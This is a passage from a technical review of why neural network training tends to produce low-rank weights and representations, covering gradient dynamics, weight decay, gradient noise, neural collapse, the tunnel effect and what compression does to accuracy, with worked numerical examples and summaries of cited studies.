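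The effective rank of the product falls to a minimum of about 1.02 near time 1.2, then rises back to 1.65, the effective rank of the target. In this example, the data therefore determine where training ends, and gradient descent affects only the path there. That path can still matter if training stops early. By time 2 the loss has fallen by about 95%, but the network still has only one working direction.

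The bias toward a few directions matters more when many solutions fit the data. Arora and colleagues studied matrix completion, which means filling in a table from some of its entries, using random 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 or 10. When few entries were observed, many tables fit them perfectly. Gradient descent found tables that had a lower effective rank and were closer to the true table than the solution with the smallest sum of singular values, a standard choice for this problem. A possible explanation from the growth equation is that once the strong directions have fitted the observed entries, the gradient vanishes, and directions that are still near zero stay there. The group also saw singular values grow slowly at first and then suddenly speed up on a table of real film ratings.

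### Small starting weights and extra layers

The dip in effective rank depends on small initial values. In the two-layer equation, a direction that starts at $\sigma_0$ reaches half its target $s$ at time $\ln(s/\sigma_0 - 1)/(2s)$. Starting from 0.001, the strong direction reaches half its target at 1.04 and the weak one at 3.45. Starting from one millionth, the times are 1.90 and 6.91, so the period with only one active direction is roughly twice as long. If both start at 0.5, the effective rank never drops below about 1.57, so there is little collapse.

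Starting size can also decide the final rank of the weights. Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks*, analysed linear networks with square hidden layers, where every weight matrix starts as a small number $\varepsilon$ times an orthogonal matrix (one that rotates or reflects without stretching). With $d$ inputs and $r$ outputs, they proved, gradient descent changes each weight matrix below the last only within a subspace of $2r$ dimensions. In the remaining $d - 2r$ directions, every singular value after $t$ steps is

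$$\rho(t) = \varepsilon(1-\eta\lambda)^t$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ the weight decay. A linear network with 512 inputs and 10 outputs would therefore leave 492 directions out of its learning altogether. Without weight decay those directions stay at $\varepsilon$ for ever. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the trained layer looks strongly low-rank. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, it may look close to full rank, although learning took place in no more than 20 directions in both cases. A rank measured on the weights can thus reflect the starting values as much as anything the network has learned.

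Weight decay slowly removes the leftovers. With a step size of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, they shrink to 1% of their starting size after about 92,000 steps, or about 236 passes through 50,000 images in batches of 128.

Depth makes the growth more unequal. Suppose two singular values are 1 and 0.01, and the loss has the same slope for both. With one layer, they change at the same speed. The larger one changes 100 times as fast with two layers and about 460 times as fast with three, and the ratio approaches 10,000 as more layers are added. In the two-layer example with targets 4 and 1, the weak direction has grown about eightfold by the time the strong one is halfway to its target. With three layers and the same starting product, it has little more than doubled by that point.

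In the matrix-completion experiments, three layers gave lower effective rank than two when few entries were visible, while four layers were indistinguishable from three. Smaller starting weights strengthened the tendency toward low rank with two layers but made no observable difference with three. Arora and colleagues think two layers might eventually match three, but only with starting weights far smaller than people normally use.

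### Weight decay and small batches

The growth equation assumes a linear network. *SGD with Weight Decay Secretly Minimizes the Ranks of Your Neural Networks* (Galanti, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a second argument that drops this assumption and applies to almost any architecture. The argument starts from the structure of a single gradient.

For one training example, the gradient of the loss with respect to a fully connected weight matrix is $\delta h^{\top}$, where $h$ is the vector of activations entering the layer and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's weighted sums. This matrix has rank at most one, because it is a column times a row. The gradient for a batch of $B$ examples is the average of $B$ such matrices, so its rank is at most $B$. A convolutional layer applies the same weights to $m$ patches of each image, which raises the limit to $mB$.

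Weight decay supplies the other half. Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, an earlier version of the same work, write each step as

$$W_{t+1} = (1 - 2\mu\lambda)W_t - \mu G_t$$

with learning rate $\mu$, decay $\lambda$ and batch gradient $G_t$. Going back $n$ steps gives

$$W_T = (1-2\mu\lambda)^n\, W_{T-n} \;-\; \mu\sum_{j=1}^{n}(1-2\mu\lambda)^{j-1}G_{T-j}$$

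The first term holds everything older than $n$ steps, including the random starting weights, and it shrinks exponentially with $n$. The sum has rank at most $mBn$. To get a bound, choose $n$ just large enough to make the old term negligible. If the size of the weights settles down late in training, then $W_T$, scaled to norm one, lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of some matrix whose rank is at most

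$$\frac{mB\,\ln(2/\epsilon)}{2\mu\lambda}$$

The formula does not include the layer's width or any property of the data. Smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay all lower the bound, which is infinite without weight decay. One can calculate whether the bound limits a real layer.

| Setting (fully connected layer) | Batch size | Learning rate | Decay | Allowed error | Bound on rank | Width |
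|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common values for an image classifier | 128 | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 10% | 3.8 million | 512 |
| The same, one example per step | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 10% | 30,000 | 512 |
| Test by Galanti and colleagues | 6 | 0.1 | 0.008 | 30% | 7,100 | 10,000 |

With common training settings, the bound is thousands of times larger than the layer's width, so it doesn't limit the rank. With batches of 128, weight decay would have to remove about three quarters of every weight at each step to bring the bound below 512. For a convolutional layer with 1,024 patches, the bound is 1,024 times larger. Galanti and colleagues call the bound generally loose, and they had to use a network 10,000 units wide, with tiny batches and heavy weight decay, to bring it below the width.

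The experiments are more persuasive than the bound. The group trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) for 500 passes through the data. They then counted how many singular values of each weight matrix exceeded 0.1% of the matrix's largest. The average count fell with smaller batches, higher learning rates or stronger weight decay. Without weight decay, batch size made almost no difference. They saw the same pattern in other convolutional and fully connected networks and in a small vision transformer.

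The formula correctly predicts the direction of each effect but greatly overestimates the rank, because it assumes that every recent gradient points in a new direction. Successive gradients in a real network must overlap a great deal, for reasons this argument doesn't cover.

### When the gradients settle

One possible reason for the overlap comes from looking at where training ends. At a stationary point, the gradient of the loss and the pull of weight decay cancel exactly. With a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|W\|^2$ and $n$ training examples, each weight matrix then satisfies

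$$W = -\frac{1}{\lambda n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i h_i^{\top}$$

Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, use this condition to show that in a deep linear network with a single output, every hidden weight matrix has rank at most one (zero if the decay is strong enough to drive the weights to zero). This is because $\delta_i$ reaches a layer through the same matrices for every example, so all the $\delta_i$ are multiples of one vector and the sum is a single column times a single row. With ten outputs, the same reasoning gives a rank of at most ten. The argument fails for ReLU networks, because each example switches off a different set of units and the $\delta_i$ are no longer multiples of one vector.

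The two authors prove a weaker result for nonlinear networks. It gives a lower limit on the ratio of a weight matrix's largest singular value to its Frobenius norm, averaged over layers. In a network with $K$ layers, weight decay $\lambda$ and training loss $L$, the average is at least $\sqrt{\lambda / L^{1/2-1/K}}$. With ten layers, a weight decay of 0.0001 and a loss of 0.01, this limit is 0.025. But every nonzero 512-by-512 matrix has a ratio of at least 0.044, whatever its rank, so here too the theorem does not constrain rank in a realistic setting.

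Kuzborskij and Abbasi-Yadkori also measured pretrained language models with up to about 6 billion parameters and found values "drastically smaller" than the matrices' dimensions. Their measure, which they call stable rank, is the square root of the stable rank defined earlier. It can't exceed 64 for a matrix 4,096 wide, so part of that gap is built into the definition. In a smaller but more informative experiment, on a network with two hidden layers of ten units, stronger decay concentrated the weights even when the network misclassified many of its training examples. The penalty alone can therefore produce low rank, even if the network hasn't found any simple structure in the data. In the version accepted for a 2026 conference, they state the results for stationary points reached by any algorithm.

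*Towards Better Generalization* (Chen, Yi and Yang, 2024) gives a much tighter result than that of Galanti's group, for a two-layer ReLU network with one output and squared error. It assumes that late in training the gradient on every possible batch has norm at most $\varepsilon$, which is small. Two batches that differ in one example must then have nearly equal gradients, so any two examples contribute nearly the same matrix. Each contribution has rank one, so the hidden weight matrix lies within $2B\varepsilon/\lambda$ of a rank-one matrix.

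The theorem depends heavily on this assumption, however. Each example's contribution is a multiple of its own input, so two inputs that point in different directions can make exactly equal contributions only if both contributions are zero. Taken literally, the theorem then describes a layer whose hidden weights weight decay has driven to zero.

The approximate version avoids this but is loose in practice. The regression experiment predicted Californian house prices from eight features, using batches of 16, and most batch gradients had a norm below 2. Putting 2 into the formula gives a distance of 64 at the strongest decay and 640,000 at the weakest. By comparison, a random matrix of the same shape whose entries have a standard deviation of 0.1 has a norm of about 26.

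The stable rank of the weights depended sharply on the strength of weight decay. It was close to one when the decay coefficient was 0.1 or 1, while at 0.01 and below the weight matrix was almost full-rank. On handwritten digits, the stable rank fell from 600 to about 1 as the coefficient rose from 0.00001 to 1. Common decay values are nearer the bottom of that range, though coefficients aren't strictly comparable across losses and architectures.

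### Gradient noise

Unlike weight decay, which a developer adds, noise is part of SGD because every batch gives a slightly different gradient. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) argue in *Stochastic Collapse* that this noise alone can simplify a network.

They begin with arrangements of weights that SGD can enter but not leave. If a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero, and its activation function maps zero to zero, no gradient reaches any of them and the unit stays silent. If two units in a layer have identical incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights, they receive identical gradients on every batch and remain copies. The three-unit layer described earlier had both silent and copied units.

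Noise can push the weights towards a trap because, near the trap, the noise is roughly proportional to the distance from it. Suppose a number is multiplied at each step by 1.5 or 0.5, with equal chances. Its average over many runs stays the same, but a run with 50 increases and 50 decreases ends at $0.75^{50}$ of its starting value, less than a millionth. Almost every run shrinks towards zero, while a few very large ones keep the average constant.

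In one dimension, with the trap at zero, the condition for attraction is

$$L''(0) + \tfrac12 D''(0) > 0$$

$L''$ is the curvature of the loss and $D$ is the strength of the noise, which is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The curvature may be negative, in which case the trap sits on a local maximum of the loss, and enough noise will hold the weights there all the same. (In higher dimensions the authors have a condition that guarantees attraction, but not one that is also necessary.)

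For a two-layer linear network trained with noise of amplitude $\zeta$ and learning rate $\eta$, Chen, Kunin and colleagues find that a direction collapses to zero if its target is below $\eta\zeta^2/2$. In the earlier example with targets 4 and 1, setting $\eta\zeta^2 = 3$ makes this threshold 1.5. The strong direction survives, fluctuating around an average of 2.5, but the weak direction decays towards zero although the data contain it. The effective rank therefore tends to 1, whereas with unequal growth alone it recovers to 1.65.

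Lowering the learning rate later can let the weak direction grow again. It starts from whatever size it has shrunk to, so recovery takes longer after a longer noisy phase. This result depends on all the assumptions of the linear example, noise whose structure matches the correlations between inputs and outputs, and a continuous-time approximation of SGD.

For evidence from real networks, the group trained VGG-16 (another standard image network) on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. They replaced ReLU with GELU, a smooth relative, because ReLU has extra symmetries that might create further traps. After training, many layers contained large clusters of units with nearly identical incoming weights, and the outgoing weights clustered the same way. The group then counted independent units, leaving out those with very small weights and treating near-copies as one. Higher learning rates typically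 left fewer independent units. Longer training at a high rate also reduced the count, even though training loss and test accuracy had levelled off long before.

Changing the batch size reportedly shifted the number of independent units in complex ways, whereas the simple theory predicts that smaller batches should cause more collapse because they add noise. The clusters are good evidence that units become copies of one another in ordinary image networks. The evidence that noise causes this is less complete, since the learning rate also changes many other things about training.

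### How much of the bias comes from the optimiser?

Huh and colleagues found a bias toward low-rank representations even in untrained networks, whereas the accounts above all place the cause in training. They drew 4,096 random sets of weights for networks with 1 to 16 layers of 32 units each, passed 256 random inputs through each network, and compared the representations in the last hidden layer. Deeper networks had lower-rank representations, with or without ReLU.

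(Their "effective rank" needs translating. They leave out the final exponential, so a drop from 2.2 to 1.4 would mean a drop from about 9 directions to about 4. They also work from the table of similarities between inputs, whose singular values are the squares of those of the representation matrix once each row has length one. In the terms used here, it is the logarithm of the entropy rank of the squared values.)

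Multiplying random matrices concentrates activations in a few directions because stretching compounds across layers. If each of 16 layers scaled one direction by 1.2 and another by 0.8, the ratio between the two total scalings would be about 660. Random layers don't all stretch the same directions, but the singular values of their product still spread apart. Huh and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide linear networks with normally distributed weights, adding a layer never increases the effective rank of the product.

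They then tested whether the bias is specific to gradient descent. They trained linear networks on a regression task using SGD, two other gradient methods, a method that also uses curvature, an evolutionary search, and random search, which kept the best of 100,000 random networks. The final rank varied with the method, but deeper networks had lower rank under every method. All the methods except random search reached zero training error. They conjecture that a larger share of weight settings gives low-rank representations in deep networks than in shallow ones, so almost any search is likely to find one.

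Deep networks start with lower rank than shallow ones, but in one test this did not explain why they also end training with lower rank. The group gave shallower linear networks starting weights with the low-rank distribution of a 32-layer network, and they still ended up with higher rank than the deep ones.

The deepest networks in this test did not fit their training data completely, which weakens the evidence, although the authors say they searched the training settings exhaustively. Incomplete training by itself gives low rank, as the network stopped at time 2 shows, so its effect is hard to separate from that of a low-rank bias. In a related experiment, deep ReLU networks had more trouble fitting simple linear functions as the rank of those functions rose, while shallow networks fitted them perfectly. Either a strong low-rank bias or difficulty optimising very deep networks would produce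 this result.

Huh's group regards its conjecture as complementary to the theories about gradient descent, and the growth equation supports this view. When $N = 1$, the factor in front of the slope is 1, so gradient descent on a single matrix gives large singular values no advantage. They gain one only when the matrix is a product of layers. In that setting, depth and the optimiser act together, and it makes little sense to separate their contributions.

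Depth alone can't fully explain the collapse either. Galanti's group and Chen, Kunin and colleagues both changed the outcome in networks of fixed depth by altering the weight decay, batch size or learning rate. A theory based only on the proportion of low-rank weight settings can't explain those effects. This theory is also the least tested on realistic models, because the comparison of optimisers used small linear networks.

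When Huh and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, the effective rank of the weights first fell and then began to rise, which they describe as unexpected and unexplained by earlier theory. Effective rank follows the same pattern in the two-direction example, falling while the strong direction grows quickly and rising as the weak one catches up. The same process may explain the CIFAR-100 result, but the shape of the curve alone is not enough to establish that.

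### From weights to activations

In a linear network whose inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the singular values of a hidden layer's activations are proportional to those of the weights below it. Real inputs have uneven singular values, which also make the activations uneven. If the data have singular values 10 and 1, even the activations of a layer that copies its input have an effective rank of 1.36.

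Most of the guarantees no longer hold in networks with nonlinear activation functions. The growth equation relies on neighbouring weight matrices staying balanced throughout training. *Training Invariances and the Low-Rank Phenomenon* (Le and Jegelka, 2022) shows that for each unit in a ReLU network, the sum of squared incoming weights minus the sum of squared outgoing weights stays constant, provided the weights keep their signs. The balance between whole matrices can still fail. The paper extends the low-rank result to ReLU networks only for a block of linear layers at the end of the network.

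Copied units are an exception, because copying in the weights carries over directly to the activations. Two units with the same incoming weights and bias have the same activation on every input, whatever nonlinear function the layer uses. If a layer of 512 units collapses into 100 groups of exact copies, its activations therefore have rank at most 100.

Under weight decay, low-rank activations also lead to low-rank weights. In the stationary condition $W = -\frac{1}{\lambda n}\sum_i \delta_i h_i^{\top}$, every row of $W$ is a weighted sum of the activation vectors $h_i$ entering the layer, so the rank of $W$ can't exceed the rank of those activations, even with ReLU. If the activations have collapsed to ten directions, decay will eventually remove all other directions from the layer's weights. Low-rank weights in a trained network therefore don't prove that the weights caused the low-rank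 activations below them.

The number of outputs also affects how many directions the activations use. In a ten-class classifier, the gradient of the loss with respect to the last hidden layer's activations is always a linear combination of ten output weight vectors, one per class. If that layer is linear, each gradient step moves the activations only within the span of those vectors. ReLU loosens this restriction by masking different units for different images. The restriction is consistent with the roughly ten directions that Sanyal and colleagues measured in ten-class networks. Neural collapse, the late-training state in which each class's activations shrink to a single point, is the extreme case. A model with tens of thousands of possible outputs is not restricted to so few directions.

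*Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (Jacot, 2022) gives the most direct theorem about activations in deep nonlinear networks. The theorem rests on how large the weights must be to carry information through the layers. The smallest weight matrix that passes $k$ independent numbers through a layer unchanged is an identity on $k$ dimensions, whose squared weights add up to $k$. Over $L$ layers the total is about $kL$. When squared weights are penalized, a very deep network can therefore lower the penalty by mapping its data into few dimensions early on, keeping it there through the middle layers and expanding it again near the output. One dimension is enough to fit any finite training set, because a network can project the inputs onto a line where no two coincide and then map each point to the right answer.

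Jacot proves that at a global minimum of the penalised loss, some layer of a deep and sufficiently wide network has nearly rank-one activations. The ratio of the second singular value of that layer's representation matrix to the first shrinks at least as fast as $L^{-1/4}$ as the depth $L$ grows. This guaranteed rate is slow. If the unknown constant were 1, the bound would ensure a ratio of 0.1 only at 10,000 layers. With more training data, passing everything through one dimension incurs a larger penalty, and Jacot argues that the network then recovers the true number of dimensions over a range of moderate depths. The theorem covers only global minima, and gradient descent may well stop elsewhere.

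## Does a low-rank representation help or hurt on a fixed task?

A classifier with $K$ classes needs no more than $K-1$ directions in its last hidden layer, and ordinary training often compresses the layer to about that number. This compression seldom measurably hurts performance on the original task, but it removes differences among images of the same class, which another task may need. Deep networks can also end up with far fewer than $K-1$ directions, and limited evidence suggests that these networks classify new images less well.

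### Neural collapse

Training usually continues after a classifier labels every training image correctly, because cross-entropy, the usual loss, keeps falling as the network assigns more probability to the right class. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this late stage in three standard image-network designs (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet. They trained 480 networks with different learning rates and analysed the best run for each of the 21 combinations of design and dataset.

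Across these runs, the last hidden layer moved towards the same arrangement, called neural collapse. Suppose the classes are cats, dogs and ships. The activations for all the cat photographs converge towards their average, so the differences between one cat and another fade. The same happens for dogs and ships. After subtracting the overall average, the three class averages have equal lengths and point 120 degrees apart, forming the corners of an equilateral triangle. The output weights for each class line up with that class's average, and the network picks the class whose average is nearest.

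The corners of the triangle could be $(1, 0)$, $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. They add up to zero, so each is minus the sum of the other two, and two directions are enough however wide the layer is. Four classes form a regular tetrahedron, which takes three directions. For $K$ classes, let $m_c$ be the class averages scaled to length one, with the same angle $\theta$ between every pair. Then

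$$\Big\|\sum_c m_c\Big\|^2 = K + K(K-1)\cos\theta \ge 0$$

so $\cos\theta$ can't be lower than $-1/(K-1)$. It reaches this limit when the vectors add up to zero, as they must after subtracting the overall average. Neural collapse therefore spreads the classes as far apart as equal angles allow. With ten classes the angle is about 96 degrees.

If the classes are the same size and each unit's mean has been subtracted, the collapsed layer has $K-1$ nonzero singular values, all equal, so its exact rank, effective rank, participation ratio and stable rank are all $K-1$. For ten classes that is 9, close to the ten or so directions that Sanyal and colleagues measured. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet it is 999, so a fully collapsed layer of 2,048 units would not be low-rank in any strong sense.

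Papyan and colleagues also compared test accuracy when a network first fitted its training data with test accuracy at the end of training. It rose in 18 of the 21 cases, and the median change across all 21 was a gain of 0.35 percentage points. It fell for DenseNet on CIFAR-100 and for ResNet and DenseNet on ImageNet, with the largest drop from 65.0% to 62.4%. This is weak evidence that collapse itself helps, because the networks also trained for longer and the group had picked the runs with the best test results in the last epoch, which favours the end point.

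Collapse is also much weaker on images the network hasn't seen. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) measured the variation within classes relative to the variation between them. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this measure approached zero on the training images but levelled off well above zero on the test images. With larger training sets, it was lower on test images and higher on training images. The rank measured on training images may therefore underestimate the rank on new ones. Hui and colleagues conclude that neural collapse mainly concerns how networks fit their training data.

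### Solutions with even fewer directions

A linear classifier can separate ten classes using two directions instead of nine if the class averages sit at the corners of a regular decagon. Theorists have recently asked whether training ever favors this arrangement.

Most of the theory uses a simplified model that treats the features as numbers that training can set freely, on the grounds that a flexible enough network could produce any features. The features then pass through $L$ weight matrices with no nonlinear functions between them, and the last matrix gives one score per class. With a single matrix, neural collapse is the best solution. Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, proved that with weight decay, neural collapse is no longer the best solution for two matrices and at least six classes, or for three or more matrices and at least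 four classes.

Their counterexample pairs the classes and puts each pair at opposite ends of its own axis, with all the axes at right angles. For example, cats and dogs share one axis, and ships and lorries share another. Ten classes then take up five directions instead of nine.

Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, showed that the same thing happens without weight decay, so depth alone is enough. Once every training image is correctly classified, larger scores always reduce cross-entropy. The best arrangement in the long run therefore has the largest margin (the smallest gap between the right class's score and a wrong one) for a given total size of the weights.

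Fewer directions help because less is lost in repeated multiplication. If a matrix has $r$ equal singular values and its squared entries add up to one, each singular value is $1/\sqrt{r}$. The product of the features and $L$ such matrices, with their directions aligned, has size $r^{-L/2}$. For nine directions and $L = 3$ this is 0.037, and for five it is 0.089. On the other hand, crowding the classes into fewer directions brings them closer together and reduces the margin. The balance between the two effects can be calculated for ten classes, with the margin under neural collapse set to 1 in each row:

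| Weight matrices after the features | Neural collapse (9 directions) | Paired classes (5 directions) | Decagon (2 directions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.62 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.92 | 3.48 |
| 10 | 1 | 12.7 | 150 |

Garrod and colleagues proved that, in the limit of infinitely many matrices, the regular polygon is the best solution among those that meet certain symmetry conditions. The polygon belongs to a family called softmax codes, the largest-margin arrangements for networks whose last layer is too narrow for neural collapse. A deep network can therefore behave as if it had a narrow layer, even though every layer is wide.

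The larger margins in the table come entirely from larger scores. If the scores are rescaled to the same overall size, neural collapse has a margin of 0.33, the paired classes 0.22 and the decagon 0.03. The low-rank solutions make the network more confident but separate the classes less well, so Garrod and colleagues expect them to generalise worse.

### When does training find them?

In the simplified model, each singular value of the score matrix grows at a rate proportional to its size raised to the power $2L/(L+1)$. This is the exponent from the growth equation of Arora and colleagues, with the features counted as one more layer. When the scores are small and $L$ is at least 2, any direction that starts with a slightly larger singular value grows faster than the others, and the network drifts away from neural collapse. The drift reverses once the singular values add up to more than $(K-1)(L-1)/(L+1)$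 in the paper's rescaled units, which is 7.5 for 16 classes and three matrices. Above this threshold, both neural collapse and some low-rank arrangements attract nearby solutions.

The outcome depends on how unequal the directions are before the scores reach the threshold. In a very wide network with small random weights, the first gradient step pushes all $K-1$ directions almost equally. Small differences take time to grow, so the network may pass the threshold while still close to neural collapse. Garrod and Keating had already found that, with weak enough weight decay, the loss has no downward curvature at some neural-collapse solutions, so gradient descent can settle there even though better solutions exist. They also found that the set of these solutions grows faster with width than the set of low-rank ones.

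Both effects appear in simulations. With 16 classes and a special initialization that makes the equations tractable, the final effective rank of the score matrix was 15 for one weight matrix and fell towards 4, the lowest value possible in that setup, as more matrices were added. With three matrices, larger starting weights gave a higher final effective rank because the network spent less time in the early phase, when strong directions grow faster than weak ones. The final effective rank also varied by chance, with two example solutions for ten classes and three matrices reaching 8.9 and 4.3.

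For a more realistic test, Garrod and colleagues put between one and eight fully connected ReLU layers on top of a ResNet-20 and trained it for thousands of epochs without weight decay. With one layer, the effective rank of the average class scores was close to 9, as neural collapse predicts for ten classes. The rank fell as they added layers, more on handwritten digits than on CIFAR-10, and generally rose when they widened the layers. Across 45 networks trained on digits, those with lower rank tended to do worse on test images. The networks also differed in depth and width, which could affect accuracy in other ways, but the result suggests that too much compression can reduce accuracy even on the task the network is trained for.

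Weight decay favours collapse within classes however the class averages are arranged. It also turns low-rank activations into low-rank weights. In *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias*, Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues (2024) show that if a layer maps the whole training set to $K$ points, one per class, every later weight matrix has rank at most $K$ at a stationary point, even in a nonlinear network. If the collapse is only partial, each matrix's distance from a rank-$K$ matrix is at most the remaining variation within clusters times a constant, divided by the weight decay. Dividing by a weight decay of 0.0005 multiplies the variation by 2,000, so the variation must be very small for the bound to be useful.

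The same paper proves that, under some constraints on the architecture, the smallest weights that fit the data give all inputs in a class the same representation at each intermediate layer. There is also a path to such a solution from almost any network that fits its training data, and the loss keeps falling along it, but gradient descent does not necessarily follow this path.

### Does compression improve accuracy?

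Huh and colleagues tested this by replacing each layer's weight matrix with a product of several matrices. The network can still compute the same functions, but its representation ended up with lower rank. The table gives the best test accuracy for a six-layer network.

| Change to the network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 57.0% |
| Two matrices per layer | 89.1% | 61.2% |
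| Four matrices per layer | 89.0% | 63.5% |
| Eight matrices per layer | 88.0% | 61.5% |
| Penalty on effective rank | 86.9% | 57.2% |
| Penalty on the sum of singular values | 87.0% | 58.1% |
| Penalty on the absolute size of the weights | 87.4% | 60.0% |

On ImageNet, doubling the matrices raised accuracy from 57.3% to 59.1% for the 8-layer AlexNet, from 62.8% to 63.7% for a 10-layer ResNet, and from 67.3% to 67.7% for an 18-layer ResNet. With 34 or more layers, the modified networks did worse than the originals. Huh's group takes this as a sign that a low-rank bias helps up to a point and that very deep networks already have enough of it.

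The gains are substantial, but low rank may not have caused them. Penalising effective rank directly gained only 0.2 points on CIFAR-100, whereas it should have helped about as much as the extra matrices if low rank were the cause. Extra matrices also change the speed and path of learning. Huh's group suggests that the combined effect of depth and gradient descent may be hard to imitate with a penalty.

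Other work gives a clearer reason why compression might help. *Gradient Descent Robustly Learns the Intrinsic Dimension of Data in Training Convolutional Neural Networks*, a 2025 paper, proves that a two-layer convolutional network converges to a low-rank structure that matches the complexity of the clean data, even when the training images contain noise. In that setting, the directions that training leaves out contain noise. The paper's experiments on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and artificial data agree with the theorem.

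*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) connects compression to a theoretical measure of how well a network should generalise. After a short initial phase, the rank of the features fell sharply during training, and it fell further in larger networks, by a factor of up to 300 in the largest fully connected one. The paper's measure, which it calls effective rank, depends on the size of the weights and reached zero in most layers of the largest ResNet, whereas the entropy formula for effective rank never goes below 1. The result helps explain why large networks need not overfit, but a smaller complexity measure does not in itself mean higher accuracy.

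### Rank from layer to layer

Compression also builds up through the layers. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Rank Diminishing in Deep Neural Networks*, studied the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of a layer's activations with respect to the input. Its rank is the number of independent ways small changes to an image can alter the activations. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a stack of layers is the product of the individual layers' Jacobians, so its rank cannot increase with depth.

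The rank of the representation matrix follows no such rule, because ReLU can raise it, as the two-input example from Sanyal and colleagues showed. The Jacobian result also does not establish how fast rank falls. Feng's group proved that the relative size of the weaker singular values declines exponentially, but their proof assumes layers with independent random Jacobians. *Transforming Rank* (2026) found that the parts of a modern feedforward block help to preserve rank. Skip connections carry the gradient around the branch that loses rank, and the placement of normalisation (the rescaling of activations) affects how much rank is preserved.

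Feng and colleagues measured how many principal directions of the last layer were enough for trained ImageNet networks to keep 95% of their full accuracy. ResNet-50 needed 131 out of 2,048, and a small vision transformer needed 109 out of 192. Both are far below the 999 directions of full neural collapse, but removing the remaining directions would still lower a network's accuracy from 76% to about 72%.

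Feng's group also found classes whose scores were nearly weighted sums of a few other classes' scores. In ResNet-50, the score for "hamster" was close to a weighted sum of the scores for broccoli, guinea pig, mousetrap, weasel and Angora rabbit, with broccoli weighted most heavily. They think the representation has too few directions for all the classes, and that such a network may do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of images.

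### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, located the compression more exactly. They trained image classifiers, froze them and fitted a linear classifier, known as a probe, to the activations of each layer. In a 19-layer VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, the probe at layer 7 already had more than 95% of the final accuracy. The group calls the layers up to that point the extractor and the rest the tunnel. Through the tunnel, the rank fell to roughly the number of classes. (They counted the singular values of the covariance matrix that exceeded 0.1% of the largest.)

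The tunnel began at layer 4 of a 13-layer fully connected network and at layer 20 of a 34-layer ResNet. Making the fully connected network deeper only lengthened the tunnel. Tunnels were shorter on tasks with more classes, while a training set several times larger had little effect on their length. The ResNet's rank was higher and less regular, with a jump at layer 29, so rank doesn't always fall from one layer to the next, even in trained networks.

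The tunnel seems mostly unnecessary but harmless for the original task. Shorter networks trained from scratch performed about as well, provided they were at least as deep as the extractor. But resetting the tunnel's weights to their initial values in a trained network greatly reduced its accuracy, because the output layer depends on how the tunnel transforms the features.

On data from outside the training task, accuracy fell along with the rank. When Masarczyk and colleagues fitted probes for ten CIFAR-100 classes to networks trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy was usually highest just before the tunnel and declined within it. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) names neural collapse in intermediate layers as the likely cause and investigates how universal the effect is. It suggests that the tunnel may be stronger in models trained on small datasets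 such as CIFAR-10 than in those trained on ImageNet. Masarczyk and colleagues' 2023 experiments can't settle this, because they used only small images and at most 100 classes.

Neural collapse can't be the whole explanation, because the timing differs. In the VGG network, the rank of the deeper layers fell to near the number of classes within the first 75 gradient steps. Papyan's group saw collapse continue long after the network had fitted its training data. The layers probably lose most of their directions first, and the variation within each class then shrinks over a much longer period. Hui and colleagues did see the last layer collapse first and earlier layers follow, though only in one small network trained on 1,000 digits.

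### Noise for one task, information for another

Whether the discarded variation was useful depends on the labels. Hui and colleagues give the example of a network trained to sort ten kinds of image into two groups of five, animals and objects. The differences between cats and frogs are irrelevant to this task but necessary for naming the kind of image. If the features collapse completely, even on new images, all images in a group have the same activations. A classifier built on those fixed features has to guess among five kinds, so it cannot name the right one more than 20% of the time.

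They then tested a milder version, in which the whole network could keep learning. One network first learned to tell odd digits from even ones, then to identify all ten digits. Another first learned to tell animals from objects, then to identify eight separate classes. Checkpoints with more collapse in the first task reached lower accuracy in the second, even when each checkpoint was trained at its best learning rate. Those checkpoints may also have differed in other ways, such as the size of their weights.

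Masarczyk's group compared features before and after the tunnel within one network. They trained a VGG network on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, and tried to recover the first task by fitting a new linear classifier. The classifier reached 56.1% accuracy when attached after the tunnel and 74.4% when attached directly to the extractor, compared with 92% before the second task. The extractor had therefore lost some of the information needed for the first task, but it still held much that the tunnel was removing.

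On a fixed task, low rank usually means that a network has discarded both noise and potentially useful information. Compressing representations to about one direction per class removes variation that the labels don't require, and this rarely reduces accuracy on those labels. For example, a network can separate animals from ships without representing fur colour, but it would need fur colour to tell one breed of cat from another.

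## How does rank change while a language model is trained?

The rank of a language model's hidden representations drops at the start of training, grows two- to threefold, and then falls again. Later fine-tuning can raise or lower it. Very long training can also make a language model worse at learning something new, but researchers have hardly begun to check whether this is related to rank.

### Three phases of pretraining

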